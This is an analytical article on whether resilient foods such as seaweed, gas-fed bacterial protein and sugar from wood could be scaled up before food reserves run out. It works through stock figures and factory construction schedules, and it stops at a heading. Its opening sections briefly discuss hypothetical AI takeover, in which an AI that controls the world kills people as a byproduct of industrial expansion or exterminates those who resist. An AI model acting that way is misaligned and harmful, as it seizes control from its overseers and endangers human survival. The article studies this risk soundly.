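# Ramp-up times of resilient foods compared with the pace of AI-driven disruption

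## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Resilient foods are foods that people could still produce at scale when ordinary farming has largely failed. Examples include farmed seaweed, bacteria that live on natural gas, protein from pressed leaves, and sugar from wood. Researchers have mostly studied them as a response to nuclear winter. But harvests could also fail if AI and robots became able to build more robots and factories, because industry might then grow so fast that it made the planet too hot for crops or took over the land they need. Could people then produce resilient foods at scale before stored food ran out?

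### The side-effect argument and the reply to it

The question bears on an argument about whether AI would leave anyone alive. An AI that had taken control of the world and cared nothing for people could kill them without attacking them, just by continuing to build. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that if such AIs held effectively all power, everyone would die, "probably as a byproduct of industrial expansion". AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* says the AI might, for example, cover the Earth's surface with data centres, power plants and factories, or scorch it with waste heat, the heat that all energy use gives off.

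Greenblatt roughly estimates that, if AI takes over, there is a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people and a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The odds are no higher, because keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, Greenblatt guesses, and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. So even a faint preference for human survival might be enough to spare people, unless, for instance, several AIs were racing and none could risk the delay.

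The usual reply is that people are very hard to wipe out. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes a test of this idea in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team began with the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out, then tried to disprove it by working through nuclear war, engineered germs and climate change. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and so would ordinary warming, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. The team did find two routes to extinction that might work: a combination of pathogens designed to kill nearly everyone, and a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. Vermeer adds that none of this could happen by accident.

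That last remark doesn't quite answer the side-effect argument. The RAND team asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, whereas an industry that kept doubling could make the planet too hot for wheat without anyone intending it. Vermeer also doesn't say what the people at the poles would eat, which is why resilient foods matter here.

On the forum LessWrong in 2026, John Clark Levin objected that people would fight back rather than let the oceans boil, and that either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them deliberately to remove the threat. Levin gives only an 8% probability to outcomes in which a superintelligence kills more than 1% of people but fewer than 99%. If that is right, a long famine beside a booming industry is unlikely, and weapons would matter more than resilient foods such as seaweed. But anyone who relies on adaptability to get people through an industrial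 disaster still needs the food to arrive in time.

### Which foods, and what they depend on

*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews the whole range of options and sets three conditions for calling a food resilient. The production method must reliably feed a significant part of the world's population, keep production high through the shortages that a catastrophe brings, and expand fast enough for the food to be available before stored food runs out. The third condition is the one in dispute here. Whether a food meets it depends on ramp-up time, which is the time from the decision to scale up a food until it supplies a stated share of human needs.

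Many of the measures in the review only get more food from what farms still produce. Animal feed takes 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuel and other non-food uses take another 9%. Growing crops only for people to eat would raise the calories available by about 70%, but it would add nothing if harvests failed completely. Other measures suit a colder world in particular, such as moving potatoes, rapeseed and other cold-tolerant crops towards the tropics. If the planet were warming, crops would have to move the other way. Mushrooms need no sunlight, but they are mostly water, and the world's 2021 crop of 44 million tonnes provided about 0.2% of minimum calorie needs.

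Four foods depend less on normal farming and could perhaps reach a useful scale:

- Seaweed farmers hang seaweed from ropes and buoys in the sea, then harvest and dry it.
- Single-cell protein is a powder of dried microbes, in this case bacteria that feed on the methane in natural gas inside large tanks.
- Leaf protein concentrate comes from pressing green leaves such as alfalfa, making the protein in the juice clump together with heat or acid, and drying it.
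- Plant-fibre sugar comes from breaking down cellulose and hemicellulose, the tough carbohydrates in wood, straw and grass, into sugars that people can digest.

They differ a good deal in what has to keep working:

| Food | Living plants | Sunlight | Working industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed seaweed | The seaweed itself | Yes, but fairly little | Little for growing it; more for making rope and drying the crop at scale |
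| Single-cell protein | None | None | Yes: gas, ammonia, oxygen and electricity |
| Leaf protein concentrate | Yes, for a steady supply of leaves | Yes, to grow the leaves | Helpful; household presses work, with lower yields |
| Plant-fibre sugar | Past growth is enough | None while stocks of wood last | Yes: factories and the chemicals or enzymes they use |

Straw is a raw material for sugar, but it is left over from harvests, so its supply would fail along with the wheat. Trees that have already grown would still be available. Only single-cell protein requires no plants at all, and it depends on industry more than any of the other foods.

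### Who makes the estimates, and for which catastrophe

Most of the estimates come from one organisation, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which David Denkenberger and Ray Taylor founded in 2017. It is small, and it halved its budget in 2025 after its main funder cut its funding. Denkenberger co-wrote the 2025 review and the main studies of plant-fibre sugar and of protein from natural gas. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker support than agreement among separate groups would be.

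The group has corrected itself at least once. In 2014, Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce estimated that sugar from plant fibre could meet all human calorie needs after a year. A more detailed study, *Rapid repurposing of pulp and paper mills, biorefineries, and breweries* (Throup, García Martínez and colleagues, 2021), called that estimate optimistic and put the figure at about 28% within the first year. In *Resilient foods* (2024), Florian Jehn, who has worked on several ALLFED studies, still finds it "quite unclear" how feasible the published scale-up times are.

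Nearly all of this work assumes an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario, in which a nuclear war that burns cities, a huge volcanic eruption, or an asteroid or comet impact throws a vast amount of soot or sulphate into the stratosphere, where it can stay for years. Sunlight, temperature and rainfall all drop. In the most severe nuclear winters that climate scientists have modelled, the world loses up to about 90% of its staple crops in the worst year. *Methane Single Cell Protein* (García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) assumes that conventional farming could be in trouble for 5 to 10 years and that global industry largely keeps functioning. ALLFED's *Resilient food solutions* says factory foods show great potential, especially if the grid is undamaged, the factories are still standing and people can still go to work.

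In the field's second standard scenario, global catastrophic infrastructure loss, sunlight is normal but electricity grids or industry fail worldwide. Without fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machines, yields of the main staples would fall by roughly 35 to 48%. In the 2025 review, García Martínez and colleagues mention that AI could help bring down infrastructure, through cyberattacks or new biological weapons, and could make nuclear war more likely. They do not consider an AI-run industry that crowds out farming.

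Such an industry would fit neither scenario. The assumption of intact industry would hold in that factories would be running, probably more of them than ever, but they might not be available for making food. In a nuclear winter, the people who control the surviving paper mills and gas fields need to eat themselves. In the side-effect argument, an AI might control them and have other uses for the steel, gas and electricity. If people kept control of enough industry, they might build food factories faster than ALLFED assumes. If they lost it, they could make little or none of two of the four foods, and the other two would have to grow in whatever climate the expansion had left. The published seaweed estimates are for the seas of a nuclear winter, which are cooler than today's, so they are of little use for estimating growth in hot seas.

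### Counting calories, and counting protein

Researchers compare foods as different as seaweed and bacteria by the energy they supply. A common minimum is 2,100 kcal per person per day, or about 6 million billion kcal a year for 7.8 billion people. Carbohydrate holds about 4 kcal per gram, so 1.5 billion tonnes would supply that energy if none were wasted. If 12% is wasted, production has to be about 1.7 billion tonnes, which is the yearly requirement that Throup and colleagues use. The world now has more than 8 billion people, which adds about 6% to the requirement. A food's calorie share is the fraction of the yearly requirement that it supplies.

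"Carbohydrate equivalent" is therefore a measure of energy, and the food itself can weigh more or less. The model sugar factory in the study by Throup and colleagues makes 47 tonnes of dry sugars an hour. People can't digest one of those sugars at all and get only part of the energy from another, so the mixture has 3.3 kcal per gram and the 47 tonnes count as 39 tonnes of carbohydrate. A tonne of bacterial protein counts as roughly 1.3 tonnes of carbohydrate because it also contains fat.

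One such factory, running continuously all year, would cover the calories of about 1.6 million people, so feeding everyone would take about 5,000 factories. Preventing extinction would take far less food. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise, defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Five thousand people need about 1,100 tonnes of carbohydrate equivalent a year, which the same factory makes in 28 hours. So a finding that resilient foods could not feed the world in time would not show that everyone would starve. For a small group, the hard part would be keeping any food source going for years as conditions on the planet worsened.

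Using a world total also means assuming that food reaches the people who need it. In the 2025 review, García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that famine would affect 32 to 85% of people if international food trade stopped completely in a severe nuclear winter, even with several resilient foods in production.

Protein and calories need to be counted separately because the headline results for single-cell protein are shares of protein needs, which are easy to mistake for shares of calories. An adult needs about 60 grams of protein a day. The bacterial powder is about 70% protein, so 86 grams would supply that amount, along with around 450 kcal, or 21% of the day's 2,100. A supply that met all of humanity's protein needs would therefore meet only about a fifth of its calorie needs. García Martínez and colleagues estimate in the methane study that the powder could cover 7 to 11% of global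 protein requirements at the end of the first year, which corresponds to about 2% of calorie requirements. Sugar can supply a large share of calories but no protein. People need both, but calories run short first in a famine of this size, so whether production can ramp up before food stores run out is mainly a question about calories.

### The test

Food reserves means food already in storage or alive as livestock, measured in months of rationed consumption. Throup and colleagues put the world's stockpiles at 4 to 6 months. In each month after harvests begin to fail, people need one month's ration. Whatever farms and resilient foods together fail to supply has to come out of the reserves. The test is whether the reserves can cover the running total of these shortfalls until production catches up with need:

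reserves ≥ sum over all months of (need − surviving harvest − resilient food)

As a hypothetical example, suppose farming stops overnight. Resilient foods supply nothing for 5 months while factories are built, and then output rises steadily from zero to 100% of need over the next 12 months. The world would need 5 months of food reserves to cover the construction period and 6 more to cover the 12 months of rising output, when half the need is unmet on average. That makes 11 months of reserves, and the world has at most 6, so it fails the test by at least 5 months.

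Warning time is the time between the first clear damage to harvests and their near-total loss. If the factories are the same but the harvest fades evenly over a year, the warning time is 12 months, and the fading harvest supplies 6 months' worth of food during that year. If construction begins at the first damage, the total shortfall drops from 11 months to 5, and a world with 6 months of reserves narrowly has enough. If governments wait until the harvest is gone to start building, those reserves will already have run out when construction begins.

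## How long food reserves last

Estimating how many months a food stock will last involves converting its tonnage to calories, subtracting what people will lose or throw away, and dividing the remainder by the calories the population needs each month.

months of food = (tonnes in store × kcal per tonne × share not lost) ÷ (people × 2,100 kcal × 30.4 days)

The 2,100 kcal is the World Health Organization's minimum for food in emergencies. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Pham, García Martínez and colleagues, 2022) applies it to an average adult weighing 62 kg. People can live on less for a while, especially if they start out overweight, and a ration of 1,500 kcal would make any stock last 40% longer. But hungry people work less, which could slow the construction of food factories.

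The formula assumes that everything edible goes to people, including the corn and soybeans that would normally become animal feed or fuel. It also makes the generous assumptions that rationing starts on the first day and that the food reaches everyone.

### The world's stocks

The range of 4 to 6 months that Throup and colleagues use goes back to a 2015 paper by Baum, Denkenberger and colleagues. *Resilience to global food supply catastrophes* gives a slightly wider range, about 4 to 7 months, based on two works from 2010 and 2014. Pham and colleagues expect stocks to be nearly or completely gone 3 to 6 months after a sudden catastrophe. Official stock figures are a better check because they are more recent and Denkenberger co-wrote all three papers.

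In November, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's (FAO) *World Food Situation* (2026) forecast that world cereal stocks would grow by 17.2 million tonnes, or 1.8%, by the end of the 2026/27 season. That implies a total of about 970 million tonnes. At roughly 3.5 kcal per gram, this grain contains about 3.4 quadrillion kcal, enough to feed 8.3 billion people for 5.6 months if 12% is wasted.

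The October edition of USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026) has lower numbers. It forecasts closing stocks of 276 million tonnes of wheat, 280 million of corn and 199 million of rice, which together would last 4.4 months. This total is lower partly because it leaves out barley, sorghum and other grains, but the agencies also disagree about the same crops. FAO's figure for rice, for example, is 18 million tonnes higher. USDA also expects 124 million tonnes of soybeans, which contain more energy per tonne than grain and would add nearly a month to either total.

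So the official figures come to between 5.3 and 6.6 months, consistent with the range that Baum and colleagues gave. They exclude livestock, sugar, vegetable oil and food in shops and kitchens, but they count all feed grain as food, even though some of it might not be milled, delivered and cooked.

Governments could store more food. Feeding the whole world for one extra month would take about 172 million tonnes of grain, or 6% of a year's cereal harvest. At $4.70 a bushel, the price USDA expects US farmers to get for corn this season, the grain alone would cost about $32 billion. Buying that much would also push the price up. Baum and colleagues object to large stockpiles partly for this reason, since stockpiling takes food off the market while hundreds of millions of people already go hungry. They also doubt that any stockpile could feed the world through a catastrophe lasting many years.

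### Why stock-to-use ratios mislead

News reports usually cite the stock-to-use ratio, which is closing stocks as a share of a year's consumption. FAO forecasts a ratio of 32.4% for cereals. Multiplying this by 12 doesn't show how many months the world's food would last. The result, 3.9 months, is wrong for several reasons, some of which make it too high and others too low.

The world uses nearly 3 billion tonnes of cereals a year, including animal feed and ethanol. A ration of 2,100 kcal a day for everyone would take about 2.1 billion tonnes, so the same stock lasts 5.6 months under rationing and only 3.9 months at the normal rate.

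The agencies report each country's stock as of the end of its own season, just before the new harvest, when stocks are lowest. For most of the year, stocks are a good deal larger. USDA's *Grain Stocks* (2026) reported 229 million tonnes of US corn in store on 1 March. Another 109 million tonnes had left storage since the start of December, so the December stock was about 338 million. USDA counted 134 million on 1 June, and its October forecasts imply that only about 50 million were left when the new season began in September.

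A world average also doesn't show where the food is. Tridge's *China holds 70 percent of the world's corn reserves* (2026) reports analysts' estimates that China has nearly 70% of the world's corn reserves and more than half of its wheat and rice. The true amounts are uncertain because Beijing is secretive about them. If these shares are right and apply to USDA's closing stocks of wheat, corn and rice, China's reserves would feed China for about 15 months, and the rest would feed everyone else for a little over 2 months. Everyone would have the world average of 4.4 months only if China shipped most of its reserves abroad during a famine.

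Stocks can even rise because food can't reach buyers. FAO attributes much of this season's increase to wheat piling up in Russia and Ukraine, where the war is disrupting exports. In November, USDA raised its forecast of world wheat stocks by another 4.8 million tonnes. *USDA Cuts Black Sea Wheat Exports as Global Trade Slows* (Good, 2026) notes that USDA raised its figure for Ukraine's stocks by almost 20%. These increases make global reserves look slightly safer, but they don't help a North African importer who was waiting for that wheat.

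### The United States after a sudden loss

In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) made the most careful calculation for a single country, examining whether the United States could build factories for gas-fed bacteria before its food ran out. Richards chose the US because it stores far more food per person than most countries and has a broad industrial base, so if it couldn't build the factories in time, probably no country could.

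The scenario is deliberately extreme. All crops die at once and no one can grow more outdoors, but people, roads, power stations and factories are unharmed. Richards says that an instantaneous loss is unrealistic. But the scenario is a more useful starting point than nuclear winter for judging an industrial cause of crop loss, because industry keeps running and there is no soot or cold to allow for.

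The other assumptions are that Americans eat 2,100 kcal a day on average, that consumers cut the share of food they waste from about 33% to about 13%, that all edible crops go to people, and that there is no foreign trade.

The answer depends heavily on the month. Corn and soybeans make up almost 78% of the calories in US crops, and farmers harvest both in autumn, so stores are lowest in September and highest in December. A loss in September, just before the harvest, leaves this much:

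| Source | Days of food, no waste or spoilage | Days of food, with waste and spoilage |
|---|---|---|
| Stored crops | 709 | 617 |
| Stored meat, dairy and eggs | 32 | 24 |
| Live animals | 165 | 44 |
| Total | 906 | 685 |

That is about 22 months. If the same disaster struck in December, the stored crops alone would last almost 70 months.

Newer data support the figure of seventy months, which Richards calculated in late 2023. At the start of December 2025, the US had the 338 million tonnes of corn mentioned above. RFD-TV's *U.S. Grain Stocks Build as Corn, Sorghum Lead* gives USDA's counts of soybeans and wheat for the same quarter, about 90 and 46 million tonnes. With Richards's ration and 13% waste, those three crops would feed 345 million people for about 69 months.

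The US estimate reflects how much of the country's harvest normally goes to animals, ethanol plants and foreign buyers, so it is a poor guide to how long food would last worldwide. Shared equally among everyone alive, the same grain and beans would last less than 3 months. Assuming no trade greatly increases the stored food available to the US because the grain stays in the country, but the same assumption would be disastrous for a country that imports its wheat.

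The September figure also has a weakness, because it allows almost nothing for losses to mould, insects and rats over nearly two years of storage. The drop from 709 to 617 days is almost exactly the 13% that consumers waste. Dry grain keeps well in good silos but less well in heat and humidity, which are the conditions to expect if waste heat from industry had caused the crop failure.

### What makes reserves run out sooner

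Delayed rationing is probably the mistake that would waste the most food. While people and animals eat as usual, the world uses about 1.4 months of rations every month, so if governments took two months to act, a stock worth 5.6 months would last about 4.8. The loss would be much worse in the US, because so much of its corn goes to animals and fuel. Ordinary domestic use would finish the September corn stock in about two months, while under Richards's ration it would feed the whole country for more than seven. Consumer waste would also shorten reserves considerably. If consumers kept throwing away 33% of their food, the 617 days of crops would last only about 475.

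Livestock hold a lot of food, but most of it is hard to use. The US has around 1.5 billion chickens, 92 million cattle and 74 million pigs. If workers could slaughter, process and store them all, the animals would supply 165 days of food. Richards conservatively assumes that only about 30% of those calories would end up in storage, which leaves 44 days after waste. Pham and colleagues estimate that animals return 3 to 17% of the calories in their feed, so keeping them alive on grain until people need the meat doesn't help. Pigs and chickens would therefore have to be slaughtered early. Cattle can be kept for as long as there is grass, straw or other feed that people can't eat, and using that feed for milk gives about six times as many calories as using it for beef.

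A slow decline would preserve more food than a sudden one. With a year's notice, farmers could stop breeding animals and slaughter existing herds at a rate that abattoirs and freezers could handle. In the US, this might save up to 100 days of food that Richards treats as lost.

Hoarding and export bans leave the total amount of food unchanged but keep it from people who have run out. Baum and colleagues expect that if a nuclear war stopped farming worldwide for a year, countries with food would certainly not trade it. Households would also hold on to their food, and some have already stocked up. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has told its members to build up as much as a year's supply. A world with 6 months of food on average could then have famine in some places in the first month and full granaries in others a year later.

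How bad hoarding would be depends on whether the concern is early deaths or human extinction. Baum and colleagues point out that later food doesn't help people who have already starved. If there isn't enough to feed everyone until new supplies arrive, sharing it equally could mean that everyone dies, and an unequal division would leave more survivors. They accept that some form of lifeboat ethics would be justified in that case. Hoarding would make a famine start sooner and kill more people early on, but it would also make it more likely that some people still had food when the new supply arrived. The risk of extinction therefore depends mostly on reserves in the best-stocked places and very little on the world average.

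Reserves would also run out sooner if a disaster began when stocks were low. Pham and colleagues start their scenario in May because stocks in the northern hemisphere are then near their lowest, with that year's harvest still in the fields. For the US alone, the worst month is September, because the country depends so much on corn and soybeans. The starting month would matter less in a disaster that built up over several years, since no single missed harvest would decide the outcome.

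### When part of the harvest survives

All the figures so far assume that farming stops completely. If it doesn't, the reserves only have to fill the gap:

time reserves last = months of reserves ÷ (1 − share of need that the harvest still meets)

If the surviving harvest meets half of people's food needs, a stock that would otherwise last 5.6 months lasts about 11. If the harvest meets 80%, the stock lasts about 28 months.

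Half of *need* is not the same as half of a normal harvest, however. FAO's December forecast for world cereal production in 2026 is 3,000 million tonnes, which is about 145% of what an emergency ration for everyone would take. If people ate all of it themselves, half a normal harvest would meet nearly three-quarters of the need. Here is how long today's 970 million tonnes would last at various levels of loss, counting cereals only:

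| Cereal harvest still coming in | Share of rationed need it meets | How long stocks last |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 100% | Not needed |
| 50% | 73% | About 20 months |
| 25% | 36% | About 9 months |
| 10% | 15% | 6 to 7 months |
| None | 0% | 5.6 months |

In principle, then, the world could permanently lose about 30% of its cereals without touching its reserves. In the last few rows, where at least three-quarters of the harvest is gone, saving a little more of it hardly helps, and the world lives mainly on its stocks.

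This table is the part of the calculation that changes most when the cause is industrial. A nuclear winter could take the world from the top of the table to near the bottom within a season. Harvests that failed because of heat or lost land might pass through every row, and each extra year near the top would give more time to build factories. But stocks could run down in the meantime. If the harvest fell by just 10% and the world kept feeding animals and making ethanol as it does now, the shortfall would be about 270 million tonnes a year, enough to empty the world's stores in three and a half years. In practice, rising prices would cut some of that use, but they would also price poor people out of the market. Unless governments moved grain from animals to people early, while the shortage still looked mild, the world could have far less than 5.6 months of food in store when harvests collapsed.

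## How long a food factory takes to build

Most published ramp-up times for factory-made foods come from one method, which Throup and colleagues developed for plant-fibre sugar. García Martínez and colleagues applied it to single-cell protein from natural gas and estimated that a new plant could reach full output about 13 months after the decision to build it. Engineers who scheduled a similar plant task by task for Richards estimated 22 to 29 months, even with emergency measures. The world's 5.6 months of reserves would run out first under either estimate. US reserves would last about 22 months after a sudden loss in September, which is well beyond the 13-month estimate but only matches the low end of the longer one.

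### ALLFED's method, step by step

The method has five steps:

1. Governments and companies spend 4 weeks organising.
2. The plant's cost gives its normal construction time, by way of a line fitted to data on UK factories.
3. Crews build around the clock, which cuts construction to 32% of the normal time.
4. The finished plant runs at half output for a start-up period, which lasts a quarter of the *normal* construction time.
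5. Builders go on to another wave of plants, and each wave is as large as a budget of $489 billion a year allows.

A new sugar plant would normally take 86 weeks to build. Around the clock it would take 28, so the first sugar would come in week 32 and full output about 5 months later. Converting an existing plant is usually quicker, because it costs less:

| Plant | Normal construction (weeks) | Around the clock (weeks) | First output (week) | Full output (week) |
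|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sugar plant | 86 | 28 | 32 | 54 |
| Converted corn ethanol plant | 86 | 28 | 32 | 54 |
| Converted sugarcane ethanol plant | 79 | 25 | 29 | 49 |
| Converted brewery | 65 | 21 | 25 | 41 |
| Converted paper mill | 58 | 19 | 23 | 38 |
| New gas protein plant | 87 | 27 | 31 | 53 |

Allowing only 4 weeks for organising is a bold assumption. The model sugar plant comes from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory, which allowed 12 months for design and organisation. Throup and colleagues cut this to 4 weeks. They based this on the 4 to 12 weeks that manufacturers took to switch to pandemic supplies in 2020, and used the fast end of that range. But those manufacturers already had working factories, whereas a new sugar plant needs a site, drawings and machinery orders before construction can start. The cut saves 48 weeks, nearly as much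 as the 58 weeks saved by round-the-clock construction. Any extra time spent organising would delay every later step by the same amount.

### Reading construction time from cost

The data on UK factories come from Martin, Burrows and Pegg (2006), in *Predicting Construction Duration of Building Projects*. They recorded how long 2,554 new buildings took to construct, from the start of work on site to completion. Only 60 of these were factories, and the line that best fits them is:

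weeks = 10.234 × log₁₀(cost in pounds) − 28.081

By this formula, a £100 million factory takes 54 weeks, and a factory that costs ten times as much takes only 10 weeks longer.

Throup and colleagues revised the line by removing some very small factories that had taken unusually long to build and adding NREL's sugar plant, with its estimated cost and construction time. The share of the variation in building time that cost accounts for (the r-squared) rose from 0.3 to 0.5, so cost still doesn't account for the other half. Adding the sugar plant is also slightly circular, since the line is then used to predict that plant's construction time. But the changes made the estimate more cautious. The revised line gives 86 weeks for the new sugar plant, while Martin and colleagues' original line would give about 60.

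A line like this has one advantage over a planner's schedule because it is based on actual construction times, which include ordinary delays. Martin and colleagues cite survey results in which nearly 40% of UK building projects overran their agreed period. NREL also knew of an oil refinery that cost $1.5 billion and took 104 weeks to build, so 86 weeks for a cheaper plant isn't obviously too short.

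In other respects, the data are a poor match for food factories. Martin and colleagues plotted their factories on a scale that ends at £100 million, while a new sugar plant would cost around £460 million. Martin and colleagues also left out refurbishments, but Throup and colleagues use the line to estimate how long it takes to convert a mill or a brewery, while acknowledging that it may suit conversions less well. The UK figures start when work begins on site, so they exclude design and any earlier wait for equipment. They may also exclude some testing, since a building can be complete before its machines can make anything.

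### Building around the clock

The estimate that 24/7 construction takes 32% of the normal time starts from weekly working hours, which rise from 40 to 168. If crews were equally productive at all hours, they would finish in 40 ÷ 168, or 24%, of the normal time.

Crews get less done per hour on shift work, partly because each one has to take over half-finished jobs from the last. Throup and colleagues estimate the loss with a formula from earlier research on construction sites:

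productivity loss = 0.22052 + 0.07152 × ln(share of work outside the normal shift)

About three-quarters of the hours in a 24/7 construction schedule fall outside the normal shift, which lowers productivity by 20%. Building around the clock would take 24% of the normal time at full productivity, so at 80% productivity it takes about 30%.

That is close to the published 32%. The equation printed in the sugar study multiplies by 80% instead of dividing by it. This gives 19%, which can't be right because less productive crews take longer. The most likely explanation for the published figure is a slightly larger productivity loss. Richards gives the loss for a 24/7 schedule as about 25%, and dividing by 75% gives almost exactly 32%. On an 86-week build, the difference between 30% and 32% is less than two weeks.

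The bigger uncertainty is whether a whole project would speed up as much as the crews do. The productivity formula was derived for sites that worked around the clock five days a week, not seven. Steel, pipes and machines would also have to arrive about three times as fast as usual, and the project would have to recruit many more workers. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes just over four crews, so NREL's plant, which would normally need about 1,720 workers, would need roughly 7,200.

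Throup and colleagues assume that workers on the three extra shifts earn 20% more. The weekly wage bill is 4.6 times the normal one, but construction takes only 32% as long, so total labour costs are 1.47 times the normal amount. They apply this increase to equipment costs too, which raises the price of a new sugar plant from $575 million to $821 million. The increase is probably too large, since labour is usually less than half of the capital cost, but it makes some allowance for a shortage of skilled workers.

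The alternatives look worse. Doubling the number of workers on a normal schedule causes so much crowding that the job still takes 87% as long. Very long hours tire workers so much that by the tenth week of 84-hour weeks, productivity has fallen to 42% of normal. Each worker then does about 35 hours' worth of normal work a week, less than in an ordinary 40-hour week. Building sections in other factories and assembling them on site could save 20 to 50% of the time, but somebody would have to set up those factories first.

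### Waves of plants

In the last step of the method, Throup and colleagues work out how many food factories the world can build at once. They add up a year's investment by the chemical, power, paper and brewing industries, $489 billion in total, and assume that all of it goes into food factories. The money stands in for things that are harder to count, such as process engineers, pipe welders and workshops that can make large steel tanks.

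García Martínez and colleagues use the same budget for gas protein and estimate that a plant costs $329 million at normal construction speed and $481 million with 24/7 construction. At the higher price, the budget pays for about 1,020 plants a year, or 530 in each 27-week wave. The first wave opens in week 31 at half output and reaches full output around week 53. The second wave opens in week 58. Food production therefore rises in steps, with long flat stretches between them.

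Plants are cheaper to build at normal speed, so the same money would buy nearly 50% more of them. García Martínez and colleagues find that normal-speed construction therefore eventually overtakes fast construction. But the first plants built at normal speed would not open until week 91, long after the world's food reserves had run out.

If there were no limit on construction, a single wave of building would be enough. Throup and colleagues estimate that the roughly 5,200 new sugar plants needed to feed everyone would cost $4.2 trillion. They think governments could afford this, given that the US passed a $3 trillion stimulus package during the pandemic, but they expect materials, equipment and skilled workers to be the constraint. That seems right, since 5,200 sites with 7,200 workers each would need about 37 million people.

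### An engineering schedule for a gas protein plant

Richards's longer estimate comes from work with Synonym Bio, a company that helps biomanufacturers finance and develop their plants. Its engineers drew up a schedule for a plant that would make 100,000 tonnes of gas-fed bacteria a year, almost exactly the size García Martínez and colleagues assume. They asked US manufacturers for delivery times on the main equipment and included time for permits, site negotiations, engineering, testing and a gradual start to production.

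The first plant of its kind would take almost 50 months to reach full operation. A later plant would take about 42, because engineers and managers could learn from earlier ones. ALLFED's method gives 27 months for the same work at normal speed.

Richards then estimated how much time emergency measures could save:

| Measure | Months saved, first plant | Months saved, repeat plant |
|---|---|---|
| No permits | 0 | 0.7 |
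| Site selection and negotiations cut by two-thirds | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Engineering cut by a quarter | 0.5 | 0 |
| Delivery times halved for slow-to-arrive equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Construction cut by two-thirds | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| Testing halved | 0 | 1.1 |
| Faster start to production | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| All measures together | 20.7 | 19.6 |

With every measure in place, the first plant would take 28.8 months and a repeat plant 22.4.

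The table explains much of the difference from ALLFED's figures. Many of the tasks run in parallel, so shortening one helps only until another becomes the bottleneck. Cutting construction time by two-thirds, which is roughly what ALLFED expects from 24/7 work, saves less than 3 months on a first plant because other tasks still hold it up. Halving delivery times saves nothing by itself. Together, the measures save far more than the sum of their separate savings, but only if everything speeds up. Extra shifts of builders aren't enough, because they don't speed up design work or the delivery of equipment such as centrifuges.

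The 4 weeks that ALLFED allows for organising could explain most of the remaining gap. If design and organisation took the 12 months that NREL allowed, ALLFED's method would give about 23 months to full output, which is within the range from Synonym's schedule. This suggests that ALLFED's critics should worry more about the work needed before construction starts than about the 32%. It doesn't prove that design causes the gap, because the two schedules divide up the work differently.

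The faster of the two emergency figures, 22.4 months, also depends on someone having finished a similar plant before the disaster. After a sudden loss of farming, hundreds of teams would be building their first plant at the same time, with no finished one to learn from. The 28.8-month figure fits that case better, but it is longer than US food would last after a loss in September. Extra fishing and sugar from wood might stretch US supplies to 26 months, which is still slightly too short. But after a loss in December, even the normal 50-month schedule would be fast enough.

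Even 28.8 months may be optimistic. Richards took the cut in construction time from ALLFED, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Richards also describes the halving of delivery times as basically a placeholder, and expects some of the assumptions to be unrealistic if every plant were built at once.

Equipment is the clearest reason for doubt. Feeding the whole US on gas protein would take just over 700 plants. They would need spray dryers worth about 16 times what US manufacturers sell in a year, and industrial chillers worth more than 60 times annual sales. Centrifuges and boilers are less of a problem, at about 1.4 years' and a third of a year's worth of sales. But a plant can't make powder without its dryer, however quickly the rest is built. The building trades look less stretched, since the buildings would cost about 1.2 times what US industrial builders earn in a year, and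 the piping would take under a quarter of the annual revenue of plumbing and heating contractors.

### Aircraft in 1940 and ventilators in 2020

Throup and colleagues, like Richards, reply to such doubts with examples of factories that switched products quickly. In October 1940, the US government asked carmakers for aircraft parts they had never made, in an order worth $9.2 billion in 2020 dollars. Five months later, one division of General Motors was making 350 aircraft engines a month. After the US entered the war, the industry's output of war goods grew 2.4 times between January and July 1942. In 2020, a Ford parts plant in Michigan began making ventilators within a month of the pandemic's onset and had made 50,000 within five months.

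These feats were impressive but much smaller than what a famine would require. The $9.2 billion aircraft order was worth less than 2% of the $489 billion that ALLFED's method would spend each year. (Richards's appendix labels the $9.2 billion as 1940s dollars, which would have been about a tenth of the US economy at the time, but it also puts the order at 0.7% of GDP, which fits only if the sum is in modern dollars.) The equipment for 700 gas protein plants would cost about $117 billion, roughly 350 times Ford's $336 million ventilator contract.

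They were also a different kind of task, because the carmakers already had buildings, power, machine tools and trained staff, and Ford had GE HealthCare as a partner. Their success is fairly good evidence that other manufacturers could learn to make dryers and chillers, which look to be in shortest supply. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly crews could build a chemical plant, connect its pipes and get it running safely. These plants would hold an explosive mixture of methane and oxygen, so skipping tests could be dangerous.

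In Richards's one example about construction itself, the number of new factories built each year in the US took three years to double, from 1942 to 1945. Richards doesn't regard this as strong evidence, because the later factories may have been smaller or simpler.

Training workers would also take time. In 1918, after 5 to 6 months of training, women new to manufacturing reached 75% of the output of the skilled workers who preceded them. People can learn basic welding in 30 days, but becoming an expert takes far longer. If a paper mill takes 19 weeks to convert, a recruit who needs 5 months of training would be ready just after the first wave of conversions finished. New workers could help with later waves, but the first would depend almost entirely on already skilled workers.

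Paper mill conversions most closely match the wartime examples because the site and most of the equipment already exist. For new plants, the historical cases are weak evidence of how long construction would take. Throup and colleagues recommend pilot projects to time both a conversion and a round-the-clock build. Either pilot would be more informative than another comparison with wartime examples from 1940.

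### One budget for every food

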